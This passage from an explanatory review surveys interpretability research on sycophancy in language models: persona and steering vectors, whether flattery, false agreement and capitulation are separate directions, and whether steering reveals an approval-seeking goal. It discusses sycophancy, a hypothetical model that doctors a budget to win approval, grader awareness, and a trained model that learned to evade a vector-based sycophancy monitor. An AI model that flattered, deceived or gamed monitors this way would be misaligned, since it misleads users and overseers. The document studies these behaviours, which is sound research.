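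The results for the larger Llama 2 13B Chat were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, it gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60. Subtraction also reduced the probability of a correct answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.63 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues consider the effect on general ability minimal, but the drop occurred when steering in the direction a developer would use to reduce sycophancy.

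### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of the method, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed in the company's fellowship programme. A researcher supplies only a trait's name and a plain-language description, and the pipeline writes the opposing prompts. The resulting steering direction is called the trait's persona vector. The team concentrated on sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried milder traits such as politeness and humour.

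Bas and Novak (2025) followed this procedure in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, using five prompts to elicit each trait, five to elicit its opposite or neutral behaviour, and 20 questions, for 200 examples per trait. A judge, usually another language model, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The averages exclude replies that fail either test, because a model told to flatter sometimes refuses or writes nonsense. The pipeline produces a vector for every layer, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers keep the one that steers most strongly.

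The original experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models fawn on the user. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reran the unmodified pipeline on the same two models and a larger Qwen model in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Following earlier work, they steered sycophancy at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and at layer 16 in Llama. Subtracting the vector at full strength brought the sycophancy score below 6% in all three models, while coherence stayed above 89%. The unsteered models had little sycophancy to remove, with sycophancy and hallucination scores between 4% and 34%.

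Some traits respond to steering much more than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Task-related traits such as resourcefulness scored high without steering and changed little with it. Sycophancy was among the five most steerable traits in gpt-oss-20b and was also steerable in Qwen3-8B. A model that shows little flattery on ordinary questions may therefore still be easy to steer toward it.

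Any large disturbance might make a model agree less, so Kelkar and colleagues tested whether the effect of a sycophancy vector, built by contrastive activation addition, was specific to its direction. They pushed the model equally hard along ten random directions and measured the log ratio of the probabilities of the agreeing and disagreeing answers to philosophy questions. On Gemma, random pushes hardly changed this ratio, whereas the sycophancy vector lowered the rate of agreement by 8.9 percentage points from about 60%. On Qwen 3 32B, random pushes reduced agreement substantially, and the sycophancy vector's effect was less than two standard deviations beyond their average, so some of that effect may come from disturbance alone. Vectors for playing a sceptic or a judge, which other researchers had extracted without any data on sycophancy, reduced agreement nearly as much as the sycophancy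 vector on Qwen and about two thirds as much on Gemma.

The sycophancy direction appears to form before any training on reward. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B throughout its pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and asked the model what he would do. They obtained working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. But the direction changed a good deal in between, as the similarity between the earliest persona vectors and their final versions was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

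Steering with the sycophancy vector had less effect on OLMo 3 after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, although preference training slightly raised the model's sycophancy scores in the stage-by-stage tests. These results are consistent because the tests measured the model's sycophancy without steering.

### Reading the direction before the reply

Researchers can also use a persona vector to help predict whether a reply will show a trait such as sycophancy before the model writes it. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a model system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection of the model's activation onto the persona vector before the reply began. Higher projections tended to come before replies that showed more of the trait.

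The signal was probably easier to detect in this test because the researchers had written the prompts to push the model towards or away from the trait. A slow drift towards flattery during a long conversation might leave a fainter signal. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar limit when they built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. Projections onto the vector rose when prompts encouraged generosity, but they were about the same when prompts encouraged self-interest as when there was no such prompt.

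### How fine-tuning moves a model along the direction

The persona-vectors team built several datasets that induce undesirable traits in models trained on them, including one of maths problems with mistaken answers. Models trained on the maths dataset became more sycophantic, more evil and more prone to hallucinate, though wrong maths answers have no obvious connection to sycophancy or evil. Across the datasets, the further training moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more strongly the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards.

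The persona selection model can explain this the same way it explains the effects of training on insecure code, since someone who confidently gives wrong answers might be careless, ill-intentioned or too eager to please.

The team could also estimate the effect of a dataset before any training, using a quantity they call the projection difference:

projection difference = average projection of the dataset's replies − average projection of the model's own replies

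In the two-number example, if the replies in a dataset had an average projection of 7.8 and the model's own replies averaged 4, the difference would be 3.8. A large positive difference predicts that training on the dataset will strengthen the trait.

The measure also worked on real conversations. The team selected samples by projection difference from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. Models trained on samples with a high difference for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models trained on random samples, and samples with a low difference generally had the opposite effect. This held even after a language model had removed samples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, for example, activated the sycophancy vector without looking like flattery.

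### Steering during training

Subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning can undo an unwanted change, but Anthropic reports that it also made the models less capable. Its alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

The two-number example shows why preventative steering might work. Suppose the flattering replies in the fine-tuning data have a projection of 7.8 and the model's own replies have a projection of 4. Training would change the weights to close the 3.8 gap. If a researcher adds 0.76v at every step, the activations are already at 7.8, so training doesn't need to move the weights in that direction. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the model returns to 4. In the team's experiments, preventative steering limited the growth of the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

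Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared how much newly learned knowledge a model keeps when hallucination is reduced after training and when it is reduced by preventative steering. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination to the same level and kept accuracy at 79%. They also used preventative steering against sycophancy while training on correct medical answers, which don't induce the trait. The model's already low sycophancy score fell to about zero, and its MMLU score barely changed.

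Tang and colleagues found weaker protection when the training data was sycophantic. Fine-tuning on data for sycophancy or hallucination raised the score for the trait to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the sycophancy score was still 28% in Llama, 60% in the smaller Qwen model and 76% in the larger one. The weaker protection may be partly because they added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer in their follow-up. Varying the steering strength changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points.

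Compliance with harmful requests changed in the same experiments, even though MMLU scores stayed stable. Under the strongest sycophancy steering, Llama's compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the smaller Qwen model's fell from 20% to 14%. On a second benchmark, Llama's rate fell and Qwen's rose. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts may partly be noise.

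### What "linear" means

Adding αv moves an activation along a straight line, but the network's later layers are not linear, so behaviour need not change in proportion. Researchers who say that a model represents sycophancy linearly mean that the behaviour varies with movement along one line. In the simplest case, each extra 0.1 of α would make the model praise three more business plans in every hundred. This can hold only within a range of α, because the share of plans praised can't exceed 100%.

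*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that sycophancy changed almost linearly with steering strength. In Gemma-3-12B, the sycophancy rate ranged from 63% to 82%, and a linear fit explained over 90% of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a vector for agreement with opinions changed the rate by 59 percentage points, and steering with a vector for agreement with false facts changed it by 22.

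Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient rose, the target behaviour typically grew at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while the replies became steadily less coherent and relevant. At large coefficients, a model may score low on sycophancy because it has stopped answering the question. Kelkar and colleagues found that some vectors at a strength of 500 made Qwen 3 32B keep repeating the same phrase.

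Steering may not work equally well in both directions either. Sun and Zhang had their model divide $100 with another player, and on average it gave away $15 without steering and $55 with strong altruism steering. Mild steering away from altruism made it slightly more selfish, but stronger steering made it more generous again. They suspect that selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction. Reducing sycophancy may have the same problem, because being candid involves more than not flattering people. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, steering against a difference-of-means direction also made a model agree less with true statements.

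### Prompts and judges

The method finds only traits that somebody has thought to name and that a prompt can elicit. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b in the usual way because the model refused to write the evil replies. Models rarely refuse to write sycophantic replies, but the prompts still determine which kind of sycophancy the vector captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the sycophantic replies used to build their vectors and found that few validated the other person's feelings, which they attribute partly to their prompts. The resulting direction may therefore reflect leaving a mistaken premise uncorrected more than comforting someone, and a people-pleasing trait would include both.

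The scores also depend on an automated judge. The persona-vectors team used GPT-4.1-mini and checked its ratings against people's. Zeng and colleagues had both GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b score the same steered replies and got similar curves for sycophancy, though the two judges could share a bias.

Sun and Zhang could compare the judge's ratings with their model's choices. In a game where the model decided how much to pay another player it had harmed, strong altruism steering tripled the ratings but increased the payment by only half. Stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. A judge of sycophancy could make a similar mistake with the meal plan by giving a high score to a gushing reply that still tells the woman her delivery costs will wipe out the profit.

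## Whether sycophancy is one direction or several

The steering experiments described so far mostly used a single direction for sycophancy. If people-pleasing is a single trait inside a network, steering along that direction should raise or lower all its forms together, including praise for the meal-subscription plan, agreement with the user's profit forecast, and giving way when she objects to a correction. If it is several habits grouped under one name, each form should have its own direction, and researchers should be able to change one without the others.

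A better test than counting directions is whether changing the activations to alter one form of sycophancy leaves another form unchanged when it could have changed too. Suppose one activation in a network controls praise and another controls agreement. Replies that both praise and agree differ from candid replies by (1, 1), and adding that vector raises both behaviours even though they are separate. Now suppose instead that agreement depends on the sum of the two activations. Subtracting (1, 0) lowers agreement as much as subtracting (0, 1), so two perpendicular directions control a single behaviour.

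### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran a test of this kind. They compared the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*:

- sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*
- genuine agreement: y = c = y*
- sycophantic praise: exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not her claim is right

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls her brilliant and answers 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

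The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions the model could answer when nobody suggested an answer. The correct answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the next best, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be right. They themselves inserted the praise into the replies. The user in these dialogues was a mathematics professor, so calling her brilliant over a simple sum was always excessive.

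They then built a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from the activations at the end of each reply. They scored each direction by how often it ranked a reply with the behaviour above a reply without it (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In layers 5 to 15 of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions scored only about 0.6 to 0.8, because those layers mostly distinguished agreement from disagreement. In layers 20 to 30, both scored above 0.97. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 at layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

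The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement may partly be a split between false and true statements, because the model always agreed with an answer it could recognise as wrong in the sycophantic cases and with a right answer in the genuine ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

Next, they steered the models along each direction and measured the side effects:

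selectivity = change in the target behaviour / max(1, largest change in another behaviour)

Selectivity is the change in the target behaviour divided by the side effect, with both measured in percentage points. If the target is praise, and praise rose by 12 points and agreement by 3, the selectivity would be 4. The side effect is counted as at least 1 point so that a tiny one doesn't produce a very large ratio. The table gives the average changes across the layers of Qwen3-30B. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and the selectivity was at least 3.

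| Direction | Change in target | Largest change elsewhere | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |

The agreement rows are less decisive than they look because the test could barely detect side effects. After the filtering, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering towards agreement in general could only raise agreement with false claims, and steering towards disagreement could only lower agreement with true ones. The researchers steered the model in these two ways, so a single agreement direction could have produced both results. They could also still steer each behaviour selectively after removing the directions for the other two from the activations, which is harder to explain with a single direction.

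The test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, avoids the problem because the model started away from the extremes. It agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its 2,451 answers and with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first figure by 4.5 points and the second by 0.2. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate, since cutting all agreement by the same proportion would have lowered the second figure by only about 0.6 points. Steering towards genuine agreement gave a clearer result. Agreement with true claims rose by nearly half, to 9.1%, while agreement with false ones rose by only 0.9 points. The reported selectivities, 4.5 and 2.9, equal the target changes because both side effects were below the one-point floor.

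The researchers also used SYCON-Bench, in which a user starts from a false assumption and keeps pressing over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering increased the model's reversals of position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither changed how much the model praised the user.

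The evidence on praise is also limited, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic benchmark for it. They had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to rate the adjective. This shows that steering changed which adjective the model chose, but not whether the model would volunteer a compliment.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) were looking for a single scale in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, but their results support the split. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, giving seven levels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. From layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the features whose average activity rose at every step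 from neutral towards either end of the scale.

A simple classifier using these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and it did at least as well on three new kinds of scenario. Setting the features to zero lowered the model's score on a test of social sycophancy to 0.33. The score was also 0.33 with a system prompt against sycophancy, and 0.43 with persona vector steering. The test had only 50 scenarios.

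Bohacek and colleagues then had a language model rate every reply for seven attributes and compared the ratings with the features' total activity. The correlation was 0.75 for overt flattery, 0.71 for over-eagerness and 0.03 for conforming to the user's beliefs. Conformity had so little correlation because the model rewriting the replies, when asked for more sycophancy, wrote grander compliments, such as "Most Illustrious Leader", without agreeing more. Flattery reached its maximum rating at the first step up and stayed there, while conformity fell from 1.68 to 0.96 on a four-point scale between the first step and the second. The features' total activity therefore mostly measures flattery, and a developer who used it to monitor the business-plan assistant could miss a reply that plainly endorsed the false profit forecast.

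### Less agreement by another route

Different directions can also have similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues tested ready-made vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. These reduced agreement nearly as much as the purpose-built sycophancy vector on Qwen 3 32B and about two thirds as much on Gemma 2 27B. Yet all three were nearly at right angles to that vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. The vectors were applied at equal strength, so if only movement along the sycophancy vector mattered, each role vector would have had at most 17% of its effect.

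On Gemma, the three role vectors had zero or slightly positive similarity to the sycophancy vector. Adding one therefore moved the model slightly towards sycophancy along that direction, or not at all, yet the model agreed less.

The comparison also depends on the measure. The proportions above come from the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The roles reduced how often Gemma chose the agreeing answer by an average of 9.2 points, and the sycophancy vector reduced it by 8.9. On Qwen, the roles' average reduction was 13.0 points and the sycophancy vector's was 20.9, mainly because the judge vector shifted the probabilities a good deal but changed few answers.

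Kelkar and colleagues caution that low similarity at one layer doesn't show that the vectors work through separate mechanisms. Later layers may combine them, as in the imaginary network that added two activations together. A small component along the sycophancy vector could also have a large effect in later layers.

Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had small and inconsistent effects on how much it agreed with users. If a broad trait linked an agreeable character to agreement with users, these roles should have made Gemma agree more. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced agreement on Gemma, but on Qwen the researchers had to steer away from those roles to get the same result. Shah and colleagues did find that agreeable characters agreed more in most of their models, but they assigned the characters by prompt, and a written description can include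 instructions to be accommodating that a direction for "peacekeeper" may not capture.

### Agreeing out of warmth, ambition or fear

People can agree for different reasons, and Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested whether similar differences appear inside a model. They wrote three personas using traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad dimensions:

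- The passive affiliative persona is gentle, flexible, dependent and not very prudent, and agrees to keep the peace and stay close to people.
- The strategic ingratiator is flexible, lively and not very sincere, and agrees to gain approval or advantage, like the ingratiators that Jones studied.
- The defensive, conflict-avoidant persona is flexible, anxious and not very prudent, and agrees because disagreement feels risky.

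Gemma 2 9B played each persona, and a neutral one, in 948 situations. In one situation, a manager presents misleading quarterly results and asks an employee to approve them. The researchers recorded the activation just before the reply and subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same situation to find the change each persona caused.

Linear classifiers identified the persona from the activations with 100% accuracy from layer 14, the earliest layer examined. A language model given only the replies picked the right persona out of five, one of them an anti-sycophantic control, 57.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. It recognised the conflict-avoidant persona only 18.7% of the time.

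The classifiers could have reached perfect accuracy just by detecting which persona description was in the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the descriptions and used situations designed to provoke each kind of agreement. Classifiers trained on these situations still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Classifiers trained on one set-up and tested on the other reached only 81.7%, at layer 22, even after a correction. The researchers accept that the classifiers may partly have learned patterns in the wording of the situations.

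All three personas also moved the activations in nearly the same leading directions, which accounted for about 40% of the variation. The differences between personas appeared in smaller components. The average changes for the passive affiliative and conflict-avoidant personas had a cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the strategic and conflict-avoidant personas. The personas therefore share some directions and differ in others, which would explain why a single steering vector can affect all three modes without distinguishing them.

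Adding a persona's eight main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the strategic persona's shift in behaviour. The figures for the passive affiliative and conflict-avoidant personas were 86% and 40%, but they varied too much between situations to be very informative. Removing such directions while the model was playing the persona had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer, so the model evidently holds the information elsewhere too. The researchers didn't try to steer the model from one kind of agreement to another, the closest equivalent to the selectivity test.

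Jain and colleagues also propose that RLHF leaves a model conflict-avoidant by default instead of approval-seeking. In 84.7% of comparisons at layer 18, the conflict-avoidant persona was the sycophantic persona nearest to the neutral one. But the conflict-avoidant description also changed the activations least, which by itself would make it the nearest. The researchers also studied only the finished model, so they could not tell what RLHF had contributed.

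### A direction that failed validation

Giving way under pressure is a third behavior that might have its own direction, after false agreement and praise. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an expression of upset, or a report that everyone else disagreed. When a model's first answer was correct, they classified its second reply as flipping to a wrong answer, abandoning the answer without committing to another, or holding firm.

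| | Flipped | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama | 43.1% | 8.2% |

A single score that combined the two columns would put Llama 8 points ahead, and most of that gap would come from how the models gave way. The models also differed in which pressure moved them more. Qwen flipped most often after "Are you sure?" (49.7%) and less often when the user was upset (37.7%), while Llama did the reverse (37.8% and 52.4%). An upset user is the stronger social cue, so a disposition to soothe people would not predict Qwen's pattern. Challenging a wrong answer led to the right one only 12.5% of the time for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama.

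The researchers then looked for a direction, just before the second reply, that separated flips from holds on the same question. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, the difference of means seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. But each activation had about 30 times as many numbers as there were replies, and with so many numbers a difference of means can separate almost any labelling of the examples that produced it. Aamir and Bin Adil propose four safeguards:

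1. Test the direction on whole questions that played no part in building it, because replies to the same question are nearly duplicates.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question and rerun everything, to find out what score meaningless labels produce.
3. Apply the same procedure to a direction that certainly exists, in this case whether the prompt contains a challenge at all.
4. Fix the passing score in advance. They chose 0.70, and the score also had to be clearly above the scores for shuffled labels.

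The pilot's score fell to 0.53 on questions held out in this way. With all the data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The thresholds, set using shuffled labels, were 0.57 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama, so only Qwen's score exceeded its threshold, by 0.01. The control direction scored 1.00 in both models, but detecting an extra message in the prompt is much easier than predicting a model's next answer.

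The failure concerns a single linear direction, at one position, in two very small models. The researchers had decided to try steering only if a direction passed, so they did not test whether a weak direction would still have changed behaviour. They point out that Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in several parts of a network but could steer it only through a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If giving way works like that, a search through the main stream of activations could miss it.

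### Models, layers or definitions

Model size might explain why Aamir and Bin Adil found nothing usable, since the smallest model in the agreement and praise study had about three times as many weights as their larger one. But no study has tracked one behaviour across a range of model sizes. Differences between model families are better documented. The same challenge had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama, and the same role vector needed opposite signs on Gemma and Qwen. It is therefore risky to generalise from one model about which social cues matter, though these results don't show how many directions a given model has.

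The layer has a clearer effect. Qwen3-30B had one agreement direction in its early layers and two in its middle layers. In Gemma 2 9B, the passive affiliative and conflict-avoidant personas shared 17 of 50 directions at layer 18 and 37 by layer 34. Both studies found the greatest separation in the middle of the network, so a researcher who looked only at an early or late layer could reasonably report that sycophancy is more unified. Flattery seems less sensitive to depth. Bohacek and colleagues detected it with at least 94.5% accuracy at all 11 layers they tried, from layer 5 to 29.

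The results may depend as much on when researchers read the activations as on where. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of the reply, after the model had processed the false answer or the compliment. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply. Recognising sycophancy that is already in the text is easier than predicting it, which could account for much of the gap between scores above 0.97 and scores below 0.60. The difference in timing can't account for the steering results, because steering changes what the model does next.

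Differing definitions of sycophancy best explain why the experiments' results differ. The experiments used the word for inserted compliments, agreement with false sums, agreement with a user's opinions on philosophy, and giving in to an upset user. Yao and colleagues had already found that base models defer to a claim in the prompt but mostly keep their answers when a user objects, so at least those two behaviours can occur separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* likewise separates agreement with opinions from agreement with false facts. The division between praise and false agreement has the best support, because one study set out to separate them and another did so by accident. The evidence for separate directions for warm, ambitious and fearful agreement is weaker, because it comes from one model and mostly from classifiers.

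A broad trait could still make several forms of sycophancy more likely at once. A person's tendencies to flatter and to give way may have different causes and still usually occur together. To test for such a trait in a model, researchers would need to measure praise, false agreement, comfort and giving way in the same network, at the same layers, and check whether ordinary training changes them together. Without that evidence, a lower sycophancy score after steering shows only that the measured form has declined. For example, an assistant could stop praising a user's courage but still wrongly accept her profit forecast.

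## What steerability can show about motives

Since a steering vector can make a model flatter more or less, it is tempting to conclude that flattery is a trait. The argument has three premises:

1. Adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations raises or lowers its sycophancy.
2. Networks represent traits as directions.
3. Networks do not represent goals as directions.

If all three were true, sycophancy would be a trait, and a developer who reduced it by steering would have no reason to worry that the model was planning how to win approval.

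The first premise holds for some forms of sycophancy in some models. Steering changed praise and false agreement in Qwen3-30B, but Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving way under pressure in two very small models. The lack of a usable direction isn't evidence of a goal either, since a network can store a disposition in a form that no single direction captures.

The second premise is partly a product of the method. Subtracting one average activation from another always gives a direction, whatever the two sets of replies contain, so the existence of a sycophancy vector proves little until someone steers with it. Even a vector that steers successfully may represent something other than sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ranked training datasets by their projection onto the sycophancy direction. The top dataset for Tülu 3 contained maths problems about invented people, such as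 a Mr Johnson who takes his three children to the pool and must work out the cost of entry and snacks. A typical answer starts with the calculation and compliments nobody. High-scoring datasets tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which steering experiments do not support. A goal can vary in strength, and a network could represent that strength as a position along a line, just as it could represent warmth.

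### How steering could strengthen a goal

Suppose a model has an approval goal and also some concern for the woman with the meal-subscription plan. It chooses the act with the highest value of

w × expected approval + benefit to her

where w is the weight it gives to approval. As in the earlier example, it expects approval of 0.7 for praise, 0.4 for criticism and 0.9 for doctoring the budget to hide the delivery cost. Let the benefit to her be 0 for praise, 0.5 for criticism and −0.5 for the doctored budget. These numbers are invented too.

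| w | Praise | Criticise | Doctor the budget | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Criticise |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Praise |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | Doctor the budget |

If a direction in the activations controlled w, a moderate push along it would turn a candid adviser into a flatterer, and a researcher who saw only that change would reasonably call it a sycophancy vector. A stronger push would lead the model to forge the budget, and a judge who counted compliments might then record a fall in sycophancy.

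If the model expected the evaluator to prefer candour, with approval of 0.3 for praise and 0.8 for criticism, the vector would instead make it more firmly critical by making it care more about approval. With w at 3, criticism would score 2.9, against 2.2 for the doctored budget and 0.9 for praise.

A vector could also change what the model believes the evaluator likes without changing w. A model with w at 2 would criticise the plan if it expected the evaluator to prefer candour, and praise it if steering made it expect the evaluator to prefer praise. Researchers could detect this by asking the model to predict the evaluator's marks. The predictions should change if the vector alters those beliefs, but not if it only alters how much the model cares about approval.

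Some vectors might not affect any motive. A vector that only made the wording warmer would have the model call the woman brave and inventive, then explain that delivery will wipe out her profit. An automated judge might give that reply a higher sycophancy score, although it would give her the same facts as the unsteered reply.

Another vector might simply make the model more likely to say "yes" or "agree". If she asked whether the plan was profitable, the model would wrongly say yes. If she asked whether she had left out a cost, it would also say yes, correctly. A test that used only the first question would mistake this for a sycophancy vector.

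### A vector that pushes towards "Agree"

Yes-saying was a problem for Yang and colleagues, who steered their models on 300 of the two-option opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. Without steering, the finished SmolLM3 model gave an average probability of 0.83 to the option that matched the user's view. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered this to 0.57, as expected, but adding it at the same strength also lowered it, to 0.65.

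In 200 of the questions, option A was "Agree" and option B was "Disagree". Adding the vector pushed SmolLM3 towards A whatever the user believed, and multiplied the odds of A over B by about 34 on average. It therefore pushed the model towards contradicting users who disagreed with the claim. It had little effect on how often the model sided with users who agreed with the claim, because the model already did so very often.

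To find out whether the vector pushed the model towards the letter A or the word "Agree", the researchers swapped the order of the options. The vector then pushed towards B, but more weakly. If the effects of the word and the letter are additive, about 70% of the original push came from the word and the rest from the letter. The pushes in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were smaller and didn't reverse as cleanly.

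They also tried steering only some of the tokens. In SmolLM3, steering only while the model read the question had almost the same effect as steering throughout. Steering only the assistant's turn removed nearly all of the push towards A, leaving a small effect in the expected direction in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and none in OLMo 3. In this test, the vector therefore worked mostly by changing how the model processed the user's message. However, the assistant's turn was only a few tokens long, so steering it had little chance to change the answer.

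A separate test used 20 open-ended prompts in which users sought support for bad ideas, such as investing a student loan in rare sneakers. A language model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Yang and colleagues compared the sycophancy vector with three random directions of the same strength.

| Model | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Average of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
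| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | 49.5 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 48.5 | 13.8 | 22.5 |

Disturbance alone can't explain the large increases in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The cause of the reduction in OLMo 3 is less certain, because one random direction lowered its score to 21.0, almost as far as subtracting the vector did.

These prompts all ended by inviting agreement, as in "The market only goes up, right?" Agreeing with a bad idea is sycophantic whatever the cause, so the judge's scores are a fair measure of the behaviour. But a model that had become more inclined to say yes would score much like one that cared more about approval. Steering in random directions can rule out that any steering produces flattery, but it can't show which of these changes the vector made.

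### Steering against awareness of graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards, describes an experiment on something closer to a motive. Researchers steered Mythos 5 against grader awareness, its internal representation of being graded, while it worked in coding environments. The steering changed how the model communicated and made some of the habits that graders encourage rarer. This is evidence against the third premise, since an approval goal has to draw on some representation of an evaluator, and the researchers could steer that representation.

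nostalgebraist, who discusses the experiment in his essay on reflexes, thinks the steered model came to care less about what the judge wanted. But Anthropic describes what it steered as awareness, and a change in awareness can alter behaviour without any change in what a model cares about. A student who forgets that an examiner is in the room may relax, though she wants to pass as much as ever.

On either reading, the result is hard to explain if those habits come only from a disposition to please the user, because the user was still present after steering. It fits an approval goal, because a model that no longer represents a grader has nobody to impress. It also fits a learned reflex, if signs of grading trigger the habit. Suppressing the representation would then remove the trigger, and the habit would stop without the model having sought approval. To tell the two apart, researchers would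 still have to change what the model believes graders like while keeping it aware of a grader.

Anthropic also found that grader awareness rose during training and was lower in deployment settings than in training. If the mannerisms depended entirely on grader awareness, they should be less common in ordinary use. But nostalgebraist encounters mannerisms that annoy him in his everyday work with Fable. If these are the same ones that steering reduced, part of the habit may persist even when grader awareness is low.

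### Control without ordinary cause

Even if a vector reliably controls flattery, it may not be what normally causes it. Similarly, an electric current through the right facial muscles can make both a shy man and a salesman smile, but this doesn't show why either man usually smiles.

The early appearance of the sycophancy direction also doesn't rule out a desire for approval. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a working version in OLMo 3 after a tiny fraction of pretraining, so training on reward didn't create it. But a model that later learned to want approval could use that direction to produce flattery whenever flattery would earn a higher score.

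A student project at Stanford gives a small example of a direction and a behaviour not changing together. Adding the sycophancy persona vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised a judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the direction could strongly affect behaviour. The student then trained the model on multiple-choice questions in which the user believed the wrong answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty for deference to the user, which a language model judge measured.

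In two training runs, the judge's score for deference on new questions fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points, but the average projection onto the sycophancy vector rose slightly, by about a tenth of its usual variation between replies. Running the first trained model's replies through the original network gave nearly the same rise, so the rise came from the text of the replies and not from a change in how the trained network processed them.

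The student next added the projection to the penalty. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score barely changed. The model had learned to write replies that scored low on the vector without becoming noticeably less deferential. The project used a single model and task, and its effects on the judge's score were small, but its results suggest that a vector that can produce flattery may not reliably measure the flattery a model produces without steering.

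### Steering and belief together

Researchers could test more directly what a vector does by combining steering with a change in the model's beliefs. They would lead the model to believe either that the evaluator prefers praise or that the evaluator prefers candour, and run it with and without the vector under each belief. They could then check whether the vector has the same effect under both beliefs.

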